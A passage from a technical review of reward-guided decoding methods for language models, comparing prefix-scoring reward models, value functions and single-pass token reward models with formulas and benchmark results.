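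Best-of-10, in the last column, samples ten whole responses and never scores a prefix. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, it gains roughly three times as much over unguided sampling as PARGS does, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of PARGS slightly more than half the time. So on these two tasks, training on inherited labels recovers only a modest part of what a reward model can contribute when it scores whole responses. On the summaries, PARGS did slightly better than best-of-10.

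### Score consistency

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, propose that prefix scores should have a property they call score consistency. If one full response scores at least as high as another, then each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a reward model with this property can guide a decoder to the highest-scoring response, whether the decoder picks tokens, chunks or sentences.

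Perfect consistency is too strong a property to be a realistic target. Suppose opening A can lead to a response with a reward of 3 or one with a reward of 1, and opening B leads to one with a reward of 2. A must score at least as high as B because 3 beats 2, and B must score at least as high as A because 2 beats 1, so the two openings must tie. Real openings nearly always overlap like this, so a perfectly consistent reward model would give almost all of them the same score. The theorem then depends on how the decoder breaks ties.

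Xie and colleagues checked how often ordinary reward models ranked the prefixes of HH-RLHF pairs in the same order as the full responses. The rankings matched 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because early tokens often don't reveal which response will turn out better. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used as stand-ins for human judges, agreed with the final order less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50.

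Their own method, SP-PRM, also trains on prefixes with inherited labels, but a second reward model vets each pair. Training drops the pair if this reference model ranks the prefixes the other way round, and gives it more weight if the reference model's scores are far apart. Agreement at 50 tokens rose to about 65%. The effect on ARGS was small. On HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 rated its output better than or equal to unguided output in these shares of cases:

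| Base model | Ordinary reward model | SP-PRM | SP-PRM without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 56.33% | 57.00% | 46.00% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 52.67% | 55.33% | 47.67% |

Without the reference model, SP-PRM uses essentially the same loss as PARGS. ARGS guided by this version did worse than decoding with no guidance, and one sample recipe for scrambled eggs ends in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Rashid and colleagues found no such harm, but their base models were weaker and easier to improve on, and on HH-RLHF they found no significant benefit over ARGS either. Training on partial responses that inherit the full response's label seems unreliable as a fix on its own.

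On GSM8K, ARGS with an ordinary reward model lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and from 61.5% to 55.0% for the 3-billion one. SP-PRM raised it back to 52.5% and 61.0%, still no better than the unguided models. Using the ordinary reward model to select the best of 16 finished solutions reached 63.5% and 70.5%, which suggests that the drop under ARGS came from scoring prefixes. The comparison is noisy, though, since the best of 8 gave only 50.5% and 62.0%.

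A better target accounts for prefixes that can lead to either good or bad responses. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible completion. Training alternates between the usual loss on full responses and a second loss that ties each prefix's score to that of its best one-token extension. The best-completion score is the limit of the soft value as λ goes to infinity, and it doesn't account for how likely the base model is to write that completion.

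Nikulkov instead aims to predict the average final reward. He adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, one for the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and one for the squared difference between neighbouring scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on full ones stayed at about 92.5%. Much of the information needed to judge a response was evidently in its first half, but the model didn't learn to use it through ordinary training. The gain depends on the model, and Qwen3 1.7B improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

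Nikulkov also plotted the scores for a prompt asking for the first 10 Fibonacci numbers. When the response had a 10 in place of the 8, the retrained model's score dropped sharply at the error, whereas the ordinary model's scores were erratic throughout. The retrained model's score also fell when a response included an eleventh number, which is the kind of signal needed to follow instructions about length.

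These accuracies still overstate how well the models would guide decoding. They come from comparing the openings of two different responses, while a token-level decoder compares texts that differ only in the last token. The averages are also taken over continuations like those in the training data, which may differ from what the base model would write. The principled fix is to use a value function, and Nikulkov's penalties have the same form as the standard losses for training one.

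### When ordinary reward models still help

Even so, ARGS beat unguided sampling on all three tasks in Rashid and colleagues' comparison, which used a separate reward model as the grader. Prefix scores must therefore carry some information, and several studies show where to find it.

How well a partial response's reward predicts its final reward depends mostly on its length. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, generated responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in fixed-size blocks and scored them with an off-the-shelf preference model. The correlation between partial and final reward rose with each block. Some of this correlation may come from prompts whose responses score high at every length, which doesn't help in choosing between two drafts for the same prompt. Quamar and colleagues also found that the scores of competing candidates varied most in the first block,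 when scores predict the final reward least, and that this variance fell by over 75% by the fourth block.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, sampled 1,000 responses to a single prompt, which avoids the problem of mixing prompts. Scores after 256 tokens correlated substantially with the final scores. Discarding every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens, although that threshold can't be known in advance. The prompt asked how to break into a bank account, so the first sentence of a response usually shows whether it will refuse or help. Sun and colleagues warn that rankings can flip when a text continues in an unexpected way.

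Where the decoder cuts the text also matters. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ends a segment where the base model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy −Σ p(v | s) · log p(v | s), becomes high. This uncertainty tends to be low within a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so the segments are usually complete units of meaning. On HH-RLHF, an ordinary reward model was more accurate on these segments than the fixed-length scoring methods in the comparison, and its scores correlated more strongly with the final reward. This makes sense because a text that stops at the end of a thought resembles a short finished response, which is the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

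The size of the unit also made a difference in Xie and colleagues' results. With an ordinary reward model and Llama 3.2 3B, choosing between chunks of text won or tied against unguided output 68% of the time, compared with 56% for ARGS.

Most of this evidence concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, which often show early in a response and then persist. Instructions to reply in French or in a formal tone are similar, because the first sentence already shows whether the response follows them. But when the instruction is to finish with a question, even a cleanly cut prefix looks the same whether or not the question is coming, so an ordinary reward model is useful only when the decoder can give it complete drafts to score.

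## Value functions trained on unfinished responses

The value of a prefix s is the average reward of the responses the base model might write from there, V(s) = E_p[ r | s ]. The average final reward in the Python-or-R example was one such value. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because it covers every possible continuation. Instead, researchers let the base model write many responses, score the finished responses with the reward model, and train a network to predict each score from the response's prefixes. The network usually has the same design as a reward model, and training it requires no new human judgements.

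### Regression on the final reward

Yang and Klein took the most direct route. They cut each training text after every token and labelled each piece by whether the whole text had the desired attribute. Mudgal and colleagues replaced the yes/no label with a reward and called the result CD-FUDGE. For a response y sampled from the base model, the loss is

loss = ½ · Σₜ ( V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y) )²

Every prefix is labeled with the final reward of its response, much as prefixes take on the preference labels of full responses in PARGS. Training with squared error averages out the noise in these labels. Suppose that after "What" the base model earns a reward of 3 in 90% of its endings and 1 in the other 10%. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label, 2.8, even though no single label has that value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average,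 the gradient for the true values, so under standard technical conditions training converges to the same solution as training on the true values. The proof requires that the base model wrote the responses. If people or other models wrote them, the network learns to predict the average reward of those writers' endings instead.

Yang and Klein's couplet test shows how this helps with a constraint that a program can check. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of each of 154 Shakespeare couplets and had to add a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. It never succeeded without guidance. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and the guided model 44%. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the guided model could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. The guided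 lines were somewhat less grammatical, with a classifier's average grammar score falling from 0.52 to 0.44.

### Bellman targets and TD(λ)

A single sampled ending is a noisy label. CD-Q, the second method of Mudgal and colleagues, reduces the noise with the Bellman identity, which says that the value of an unfinished text is the average of the values one token later:

V(s) = Σ p(v | s) · V(s, v)

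For a finished response, the value is the reward. CD-Q computes the right-hand side with the network's current estimates, uses the result as the training target for V(s), and again minimises the squared error. In the Python example, the base model writes the end token with a probability of 15% (value 1), "What" with 60% (value 2.8) and "It" with 25% (value 0.5). The target for the text before them is the weighted average, 1.96, whichever token comes next in the training example.

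The training text can come from any source, because the averaging uses the base model's own probabilities. But the targets depend on estimates that are wrong at first, and accurate values have to spread backwards from the finished responses. Zhou and colleagues train only on final rewards because such targets are notoriously unstable with deep networks.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, mix the two kinds of target with a standard algorithm called TD(λ). Its λ has nothing to do with the guidance strength, so call it m here:

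targetₜ = (1 − m) · V(sₜ₊₁) + m · targetₜ₊₁

The last target is the final reward, and setting m = 1 makes every earlier target the final reward too, as in CD-FUDGE. With m = 0, each earlier target is the value estimate one token later. CD-Q is similar but averages the estimate over all possible next tokens instead of using the one sampled. Han and colleagues mostly used m = 0.95, which makes the final reward 36% of the target 20 tokens before the end and less than 1% of it 100 tokens before the end. On HH-RLHF dialogues, m = 0.95 earned more reward than m = 1 at a given KL divergence.

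During decoding, Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) runs the value model once for each of the top-k candidate tokens and gives all other tokens the candidates' average value. Han and colleagues also tried a network that outputs values for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at once, but it did worse. They attribute this to rare tokens, which appear so seldom in the training data that the network's values for them stay arbitrary and, when high, can mislead the decoder. Restricting this network to likely tokens helped a lot, as did splitting its output into a value for the prefix and an adjustment for each token, but no version matched the ordinary value model.

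With GPT-4 as the judge, VAS beat PPO in 60% of comparisons on one-sentence summaries and was about level with the best of 128 samples (49%). A test with GPT-3.5 comes closer to instruction following. The model had to turn a home-search request into the correct sequence of calls to a search tool. Han and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter value model on whether GPT-3.5's answers to 8,000 such requests had succeeded, then used it to rescore the five most likely tokens at each step.

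| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With VAS |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool only | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

The gain is twice as large with the better prompt. Prompting and guidance evidently complement each other here, probably because the five candidates include the right call more often when the model has an example to follow.

### How accurate the learned values are

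Han and colleagues measured their value model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with the average reward from ten base-model completions of each half-finished response. Tripling the training data reduced the value model's squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the average reward of the guided output from 0.29 to 0.41. Better value estimates lead to better guidance, but the estimates can be poor even in easy cases.

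Mudgal and colleagues tested their value functions on finished responses, where nothing is left to predict and a perfect value function would agree with the reward model. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, the reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the gap. A mismatch between the training and test text may also have contributed, since the value functions were trained on replies to Reddit conversations.

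Token-by-token guidance with these value functions did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness over the baselines. They did substantially better when used to choose between longer blocks of text. They also did well token by token when the reward was response length. In that setting, both achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than PPO, DPO and IPO (the last two train the language model directly on preferences). Length is an easier target because it can be measured exactly, whereas training labels based on preference scores all contain the reward model's errors.

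The value functions transferred well to larger models. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q for the smallest PaLM 2 model. Without retraining, it guided one larger PaLM 2 model toward longer responses and another toward more helpful ones, performing about as well as best-of-N in both cases.

### The distribution gap

Han and colleagues train only on text from the base model, assuming that the base model needs to change only slightly. Stronger guidance breaks this assumption, because the value function must then score prefixes that the base model rarely writes. The pretrained model in the earlier example gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, so with four samples per prompt, only about 4% of prompts have even one excellent answer in the training data. At λ = 3, an exact guided decoder would write an excellent answer 97% of the time, so the value function would mostly be scoring a kind of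 text it had hardly been trained on.

Collecting training data with the guided model closes this gap but requires choosing which model finishes the responses. Zhou and colleagues let the guided model write up to a random point and the base model write the rest. The prefixes are typical of guided decoding, while the final rewards still come from the base model's endings, as the formula for the soft value requires. Zhou and colleagues add the new examples to the old ones, retrain and repeat.

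### Iterative Value Refinement

Liu and colleagues, who first posted their method in March 2025, let the guided model write the whole response. Iterative Value Refinement (IVR) has two rounds:

1. The base model writes four responses to each training prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, and the reward model scores them.
2. A value model learns to predict the final reward from every prefix, with the same squared error as CD-FUDGE.
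3. The base model, now guided by this value model with λ = 2, writes new responses, and the reward model scores those.
4. The value model trains again, on the new responses.

After the second round, the value model predicts what the guided model will achieve from a prefix. This target overshot the reward-tilted distribution in the A/B example, but it is sensible for a decoder that only searches for high reward.

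Liu and colleagues tested IVR on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on HH-RLHF dialogues with an 8-billion-parameter one. The reward and value models had 1 billion parameters. On summaries, IVR reached a reward of about 3.5 at a token-level KL divergence of 0.8. FUDGE, VAS and ARGS stayed below 3.2 and got worse beyond a divergence of 0.4, as one would expect from the distribution gap. On dialogues at a divergence of 0.3, IVR reached 1.75, compared with about 1.5 for VAS and 1.3 for FUDGE. DPO levelled off at 1.65.

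They also used each value function in a beam search, which samples several continuations at a time and keeps those with the highest values:

| Average reward | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| IVR, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, both rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Most of the improvement on dialogues comes from the second round, which adds almost nothing on summaries. Summaries are short and tied to the post, so guided ones may not differ much from what the base model would write. The second round also adds training data, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the gain on dialogues, because going from four to five samples per prompt in the first round made little difference there. A third round raised the reward only to 3.15.

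All these rewards come from the reward model used to train IVR, so a separate judge is an important check. With GPT-4 as the judge, IVR beat the base model in 77.5% of dialogues, compared with 72.5% for DPO, 68.5% for VAS and 64.9% for FUDGE, though IVR used eight times as much training computation as the last two. On AlpacaEval 2, IVR raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's length-controlled win rate to 26.0%.

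For the same instruction-following task, Liu and colleagues trained a value function on responses from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct and used it to guide a smaller and a larger model as well:

| Average reward | 1B base model | 3B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | −7.71 | 1.56 | 7.67 |
| With IVR | 3.78 | 13.34 | 20.42 |
| Gain | 11.49 | 11.78 | 12.75 |

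The gain hardly depends on the base model, even though the training data came only from the 3B model. By the reward model's scores, the guided 1B model outperforms the unguided 3B, and the guided 3B outperforms the unguided 8B. No independent judge checked these scores.

A matching base model may even be a disadvantage. In a test against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Liu and colleagues trained one value function on Llama 3 8B Instruct and another on an "uncensored" variant. The second worked better on both models. It raised the uncensored model's share of safe responses from 65% to 86%, while the first raised it to 81%. With 200 test prompts, this difference could be chance, but Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the uncensored model's more varied responses. A value function can hardly learn to tell good openings from bad ones if nearly all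 its examples turn out well.

### Small errors at every token

Even small errors in a value function can lead to bad guidance, because the decoder uses it hundreds of times per response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response passes if it contains no *c*. With exact values, the guided decoder writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the value estimates are 10% too high whenever the last letter is an *a*, the decoder writes *a* 52.4% of the time. In 1,000 letters, it writes about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, while chance would typically shift the count by about 16. All the responses still pass, but their distribution is wrong, and the error relative to chance variation grows with the square root of the length.

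Delayed value estimates can be worse, because if each prefix gets the value of the text one token earlier, all candidates get the same score and guidance has no effect. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the decoder delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, adds or removes a token at random, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the value estimates, so it can still undo a bad choice when the estimates are delayed. If VGB runs long enough, its finished responses follow the target distribution even when the values of unfinished ones are inaccurate, as long as the final rewards are exact. It outperformed simpler samplers at writing balanced brackets and Python test cases, but the researchers did not test it on chat instructions.

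They also prove that errors don't build up if the estimates are consistent with each other, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward. For pass/fail rewards, this consistency condition is the Bellman identity that CD-Q trains toward. That is a reason to use Bellman targets, and it wouldn't show up in a comparison of average errors.

Hu and colleagues found a different weakness in regression on the final reward. After the first few tokens, the predictions of their value models became almost constant, which leaves little to choose between candidates. They propose a loss that compares only the average prediction over a response with its reward:

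loss = ( (1/T) · Σₜ V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y) )²

They trained both versions on existing responses from many models, and a separate reward model graded the guided output on 100 AlpacaEval prompts:

| Average reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.81 | −17.96 |
| ARGS | −9.57 | −18.05 |
| Regression at every prefix | 3.13 | −12.43 |
| Regression on the average | 5.53 | −8.52 |

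The new loss performs better, but it no longer trains the model to predict the true value. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of passing until its midpoint, where the outcome becomes certain. If it passes, the true values are 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, which average 0.75 rather than the reward of 1. The new loss is lower if the model instead predicts 1.5 in the second half of a passing response and −0.5 in the second half of a failing one. Exaggerating the differences this way acts like raising λ, so stronger guidance may explain part of the improvement.

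Two papers from 2026 reduce the damage from noisy values by using them less. Hu and colleagues apply guidance only where the base model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by entropy. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results for nearly all their models, and steering more did not help and sometimes hurt. Inference-time guidance at every token had been the default, so this is a small change to any of the methods above.

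*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* instead blocks every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the proportions among the rest alone. An error then matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. For pass/fail rewards and exact values, the method also limits needless interference. If the base model passes with probability p on a given prompt, the filter affects at most a share

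c · (1 − p) / ( (1 − c) · p )

of the responses that would have passed anyway. With p = 80% and c = 0.3, that is 11%. When random noise was added to the value estimates in safety tests, the filter produced more harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 settings. However, it was already ahead without noise, and on one of the three datasets the noise cut its lead from 14 points to 8. The experiments support the filter itself more than its robustness.

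### Responses the base model hardly ever writes

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that IVR cannot reach some good responses because it considers only the top-k candidates. Token-level guidance fails when a response needs a token to which the base model gives almost no probability, but it can reach extremely rare responses if every token is fairly likely given the tokens before it. In the three-letter example of Rohatgi and colleagues, a 100-letter response avoids c by chance about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so sampling whole responses is impractical. Guidance with exact values, however, only needs to raise the probability of a and b by half at each step.

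The value function also needs successful examples to learn from, and a base model that never succeeds provides none. Yang and Klein had this problem with couplets, since their 10 million training samples contained practically no correct ones. They avoided it by using a separate predictor for each of the three requirements, since the base model often meets each one by chance. An instruction with several constraints could be split up in the same way if the constraints are roughly independent.

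Splitting doesn't help if the base model lacks a skill that every good response needs. When Hu and colleagues guided 20% to 40% of tokens, pretrained Qwen3 models matched their instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Pretrained Llama 3 models matched theirs on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the base models' lack of fluency.

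## Reward models that score every next token in one pass

A reward model or value function of the usual design takes one text and returns one number. To compare ten candidates for the next token, a decoder has to run it ten times at each step, or 2,000 times for a 200-token response. If every run reprocessed the response from the start, the scorer would process about 201,000 tokens. Deng and Raffel avoided this repetition with a scorer that processes text strictly from left to right. Its internal states for earlier tokens never change, so the decoder can store them and feed in only the new token. This reduces the total to 2,000 tokens, but the scorer still has to process all ten candidates at each step.

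A language model scores every possible next token in a single run over the text. The run produces an internal state h for the last position, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers. The model then takes the dot product of h with a stored vector e_v for each token v in the vocabulary, giving logit(v) = h · e_v. A scorer with the same kind of output layer needs only one run per step, however many candidates the decoder considers. GeDi and DExperts already used this design for toxicity and tone. Human preferences are harder to fit into it because annotators compare whole responses, while the output layer has to score single tokens.

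### GenARM's autoregressive reward model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a language model as the reward model. The reward of a response is the log-probability that this model gives it, which is a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here π_r is the reward model's own next-token distribution. It learns from ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss,

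loss = −log σ( β_r · [ log π_r(y⁺ | x) − log π_r(y⁻ | x) ] )

where β_r is a fixed scale. The decoder then multiplies the two models' probabilities:

π(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^λ

This is the same as adding λ · log π_r(v | s) to each logit. Xu and colleagues trained one such model on harmlessness data and used it to score two answers about dealing with people who disagree. "Respect" and "kind" scored high in the harmless answer, and "ignore" and "cruel" scored low in the harmful one.

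Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can in principle be replaced by an equivalent log-probability, even though log-probabilities can't be positive and the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. Subtracting log Σ exp(r) from the reward r, where the sum runs over all responses to the prompt, gives a log-probability. The subtracted amount is the same for every response, so the Bradley-Terry preferences and the reward-tilted distribution don't change. For example, if a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the amount is 3.17, and the new rewards of −3.17, −2.17 and −0.17 are the logarithms of about 4%, 11% and 84%.

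They also prove that only one distribution π_r represents a given reward. In an ordinary reward model, as Rashid and colleagues showed, the contributions of single tokens can take any values that add up to the right total. With π_r, a split such as 5, −7 and 4 is impossible, because every contribution is the logarithm of a probability and so cannot be positive. However, a real preference dataset covers only a tiny share of all responses, so most token scores still depend on how the network generalises.

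The theorem concerns rewards of whole responses and does not make the token-by-token rule exact. In the earlier example, where A always leads to a reward of 1 and B to 0 or 2, the target gives B a probability of 0.61 at λ = 1. The only π_r that represents these rewards gives B 0.76, and so does GenARM's rule, because the base probabilities are equal. The probabilities differ from the target because π_r(B) adds up exp(r) over the endings of B without weighting them by their probability under the base model, and B has two endings while A has one. If the base model could word A's ending in two ways, both worth 1, GenARM's probability for B would drop to 0.61, although neither option would be better or worse than before. Xu and colleagues mention an interpretation that fits this behaviour. Under one model of human preference, log π_r measures a token's advantage in a problem whose objective adds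 reward and entropy, and a token with more possible endings scores better on entropy.

GenARM did well for its time in a test where LLaMA-7B models answered 300 HH-RLHF prompts and GPT-4 compared their answers. Transfer-Q, one of the competing methods, extends each candidate by 20 tokens before scoring it.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against ARGS | 65% | 8% | 26% |
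| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48% | 7% | 45% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24% | 5% | 71% |

ARGS and GenARM used reward models of the same size, initialised from the same model and trained on the same dataset, so the large gap between their results against DPO is good evidence for scoring tokens directly. The gap may be wider for long answers. On AlpacaEval 2, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual λ of 1.5, and Xu and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4. On the same benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter GenARM reward model improved a 70-billion-parameter model by most of what DPO training would have.

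*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to this kind of training. First, a single preference label has to account for every token in a response, so neutral words such as "and" can get high scores only because they raise the preferred response's total. This seems right, and it is a milder form of the old problem of token contributions. Second, the paper argues that the guided model converges to imitating the small reward model, which would limit its quality. In GenARM's formula, this happens only as λ grows large. At λ = 1 both models have equal weight, and the 7B scorer did improve the 70B model.

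Shen and colleagues instead derive token rewards from the base model. They run it on existing responses with two prompts, one asking for helpful answers and one asking for answers that omit critical information. A token counts as important if its log-probabilities under the two prompts differ greatly. They give important tokens a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, give all other tokens zero, and train a small model on these rewards. But importance depends only on the size of the difference, so a token that is much more likely under the unhelpful prompt still gets a positive reward when it occurs in a preferred response.

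### Several objectives at once

One-pass scores are easy to combine. With one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, GenARM's rule becomes

π(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · π₁(v | s)^λ₁ · π₂(v | s)^λ₂

and a user can shift the balance without any retraining. Xu and colleagues asked how to post tweets that look like they come from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused outright. GenARM with equal weights advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

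The weights are hard to interpret, though, because separately trained reward models have different scales. Xu and colleagues varied the weight for helpfulness between 0 and 1 but the one for harmlessness between 0 and 5. The decoder also has to run one reward model per objective. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, address both problems by training a single reward model that takes the list of weights α as an input. They freeze a pretrained model and add a small correction to its weight matrices:

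θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B · W(α) · A

A and B are thin matrices, s is a constant, and W is a tiny matrix, part of which a linear layer computes from α. At each training step, the researchers draw random weights for the objectives and minimise the weighted sum of their preference losses. To test whether responses match the requested balance, they multiply each objective's weight by its reward and add up the products. On prompts that pit helpfulness against harmlessness, this sum averaged 0.80 with GenARM and 2.59 with PARM. When the same 7B reward models guided a 65B model, the averages were 1.81 with GenARM and 3.46 with PARM.

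Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's separate parameters for each objective still interfere with each other. UniARM computes one set of features for all objectives, then rescales and shifts them:

h′ = (1 + γ) · h + η

The vectors γ and η depend on a weighted mix of embeddings, one for each objective's written description. On the safety task, this improved the match between weights and rewards by another 30% over PARM, but by only 7% when the scorer guided a larger model.

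The methods in these papers balance broad qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. An application could add brevity or formality as objectives, but it would need preference labels for each, and there are none for a user's one-off request for three bullet points.

### What a shared output layer gives up

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, analyze how scoring all tokens at once limits a reward model. The correct rewards form a table with a row for every unfinished text and a column for every token. A model that reads each candidate token separately passes it through all its layers, so it can fill such a table almost freely. A one-pass model computes each cell from a row vector and a column vector of d numbers each. Its table therefore has a rank of at most d, so every row is a weighted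 sum of the same d patterns. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

Troshin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that allows some combinations of first and last name and blocks others, so that the right last name depends entirely on the first. With n such names, the table can need a rank of n, and a scorer with d below n can't reproduce it exactly. However, a decoder doesn't need an exact copy. If each first name has one correct last name, two dimensions are enough to rank it first, by spreading the names around a circle and giving each matching pair the same direction. But with 1,000 names, the correct one would score only about 0.00002 higher than its neighbour, a margin too small to be useful for guidance. Low rank therefore mainly limits how clearly a scorer can separate many context-dependent cases at once.

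For toxicity and sentiment the limit doesn't seem to matter. Troshin and colleagues computed the table for Deng and Raffel's scorer, which reads candidates one by one, and its rank tended to stay below the model's dimension even though the design allows more. They then built a one-pass version:

r(v | s) = h · w + h · W e_v

The term h · w scores the text so far. It is useful in training, but it is the same for all candidates and so cancels in the softmax. The other term adjusts the score for the individual token. A penalty pulls this adjustment toward zero for randomly drawn tokens, so that the scorer does not change the base model's choice where it has learned nothing about a token. Han and colleagues had traced the poor results of their own all-token value model to arbitrary scores for rare tokens, the problem this penalty is meant to address.

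The one-pass scorer worked best when trained to copy the slower scorer's scores. It then matched the slower scorer's trade-off between low toxicity and fluency, and did slightly better on sentiment. Training directly on the labelled texts gave slightly worse results. Both tasks are easy in one respect, because a token's effect depends little on context. An insult, for example, is toxic almost anywhere. Whether a token helps to follow an instruction depends on the instruction, so the required rank could be much higher. Troshin and colleagues also point out that GenARM's proof of full expressiveness does not account for this rank bottleneck.

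*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (ICML 2025) also uses the one-pass output in training. Its reward model, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best possible completion, so training needs the highest score among all one-token extensions. FaRMA finds that maximum in a single run, whereas an ordinary reward model would need one run for every token in the vocabulary.

The paper defends this target with an example similar to the one Zhou and colleagues used against expected values. One opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4, so Controlled Decoding prefers the second. The paper concludes that a value function should not depend on the base model, because guidance is meant to improve that model.

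That conclusion goes too far, because the soft value depends on the base model and still gets this case right, with values of 5.3 and 4 at λ = 1. If the base model would reach the reward of 6 only 1% of the time, the soft value of the risky opening drops to 1.4, because reaching that ending would add 4.6 in KL divergence. FaRMA's value would remain 6, so using it gives up control over how far the output moves from the base model. In practice, FaRMA also risks overestimating the value, because the highest of many thousands of noisy estimates is usually too high.

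Even so, FaRMA did well in the paper's tests, where a separate reward model graded the responses:

| Average reward | TL;DR summaries | HH-RLHF dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 1.73 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so the lead over PARGS is convincing on summaries but not on dialogues.

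### SyRuP: a separate memory for the system prompt

The designs described so far process the prompt and the response as one long text. An instruction at the start influences the score only through the internal state at the last token. SyRuP, which Kim and colleagues published in July 2026, gives the reward model direct access to the system prompt at every step.

Its reward head is a small network on top of the frozen base model. The base model first processes the system prompt by itself, and the decoder stores the resulting vectors H_s, one per token. They stay the same for the whole response. The user's message and the response so far give a second set of vectors, H_c. The head then compares the two sets by cross-attention:

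A = softmax( (H_c W_Q)(H_s W_K)ᵀ / √d ) · H_s W_V

For each position in the conversation, this formula computes how relevant each token of the system prompt is and returns a correspondingly weighted average of the prompt's vectors. If the response is about to greet the user, for example, the head can put most of the weight on the words of the system prompt that set the tone. A two-layer network merges A with H_c, and its output at the last position is a vector z_t. The score of a candidate token is

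r_t(v) = z_t · e_v

where e_v is the base model's own output vector for that token. Training adjusts only the three matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V and the two-layer network.

The head trains on about 65,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the reward of a response is the average of its token scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but the rejected one follows a different system prompt. In one pair, the system prompt asks for lunchbox notes built around a child's favourite characters and hobbies. The preferred response has notes for a young astronaut and an aspiring superhero, while the rejected one offers pleasant general encouragement. Since the rejected response is usually decent in itself, the head can't rely on general quality and has to learn what the system prompt asks for. But the loss constrains only the average over a response, and the scores aren't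 normalised as they are in GenARM, so Rashid and colleagues' objection to arbitrary token contributions applies in full.

SyRuP adds a contrastive signal that needs no training. The base model runs a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the system prompt, and the decoder takes the difference between the logits:

Δ_t(v) = logit(v) − logit_neutral(v)

By Bayes' rule, exp(Δ_t(v)) is proportional, across candidate tokens v, to the factor by which v multiplies the odds that the text comes from the model with the system prompt rather than the neutral one. GeDi used the same idea for fixed attributes, but here the attribute can be anything a developer writes into the prompt.

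The decoder considers the ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest total:

logit(v) + λ_r · r_t(v) + λ_c · Δ_t(v)

Kim and colleagues set λ_r = 0.05 and λ_c = 2. Suppose the system prompt asks for formal English, the response so far is "I would", and the candidates are again "want", "prefer" and "need". With invented neutral logits and rewards, the choice looks like this:

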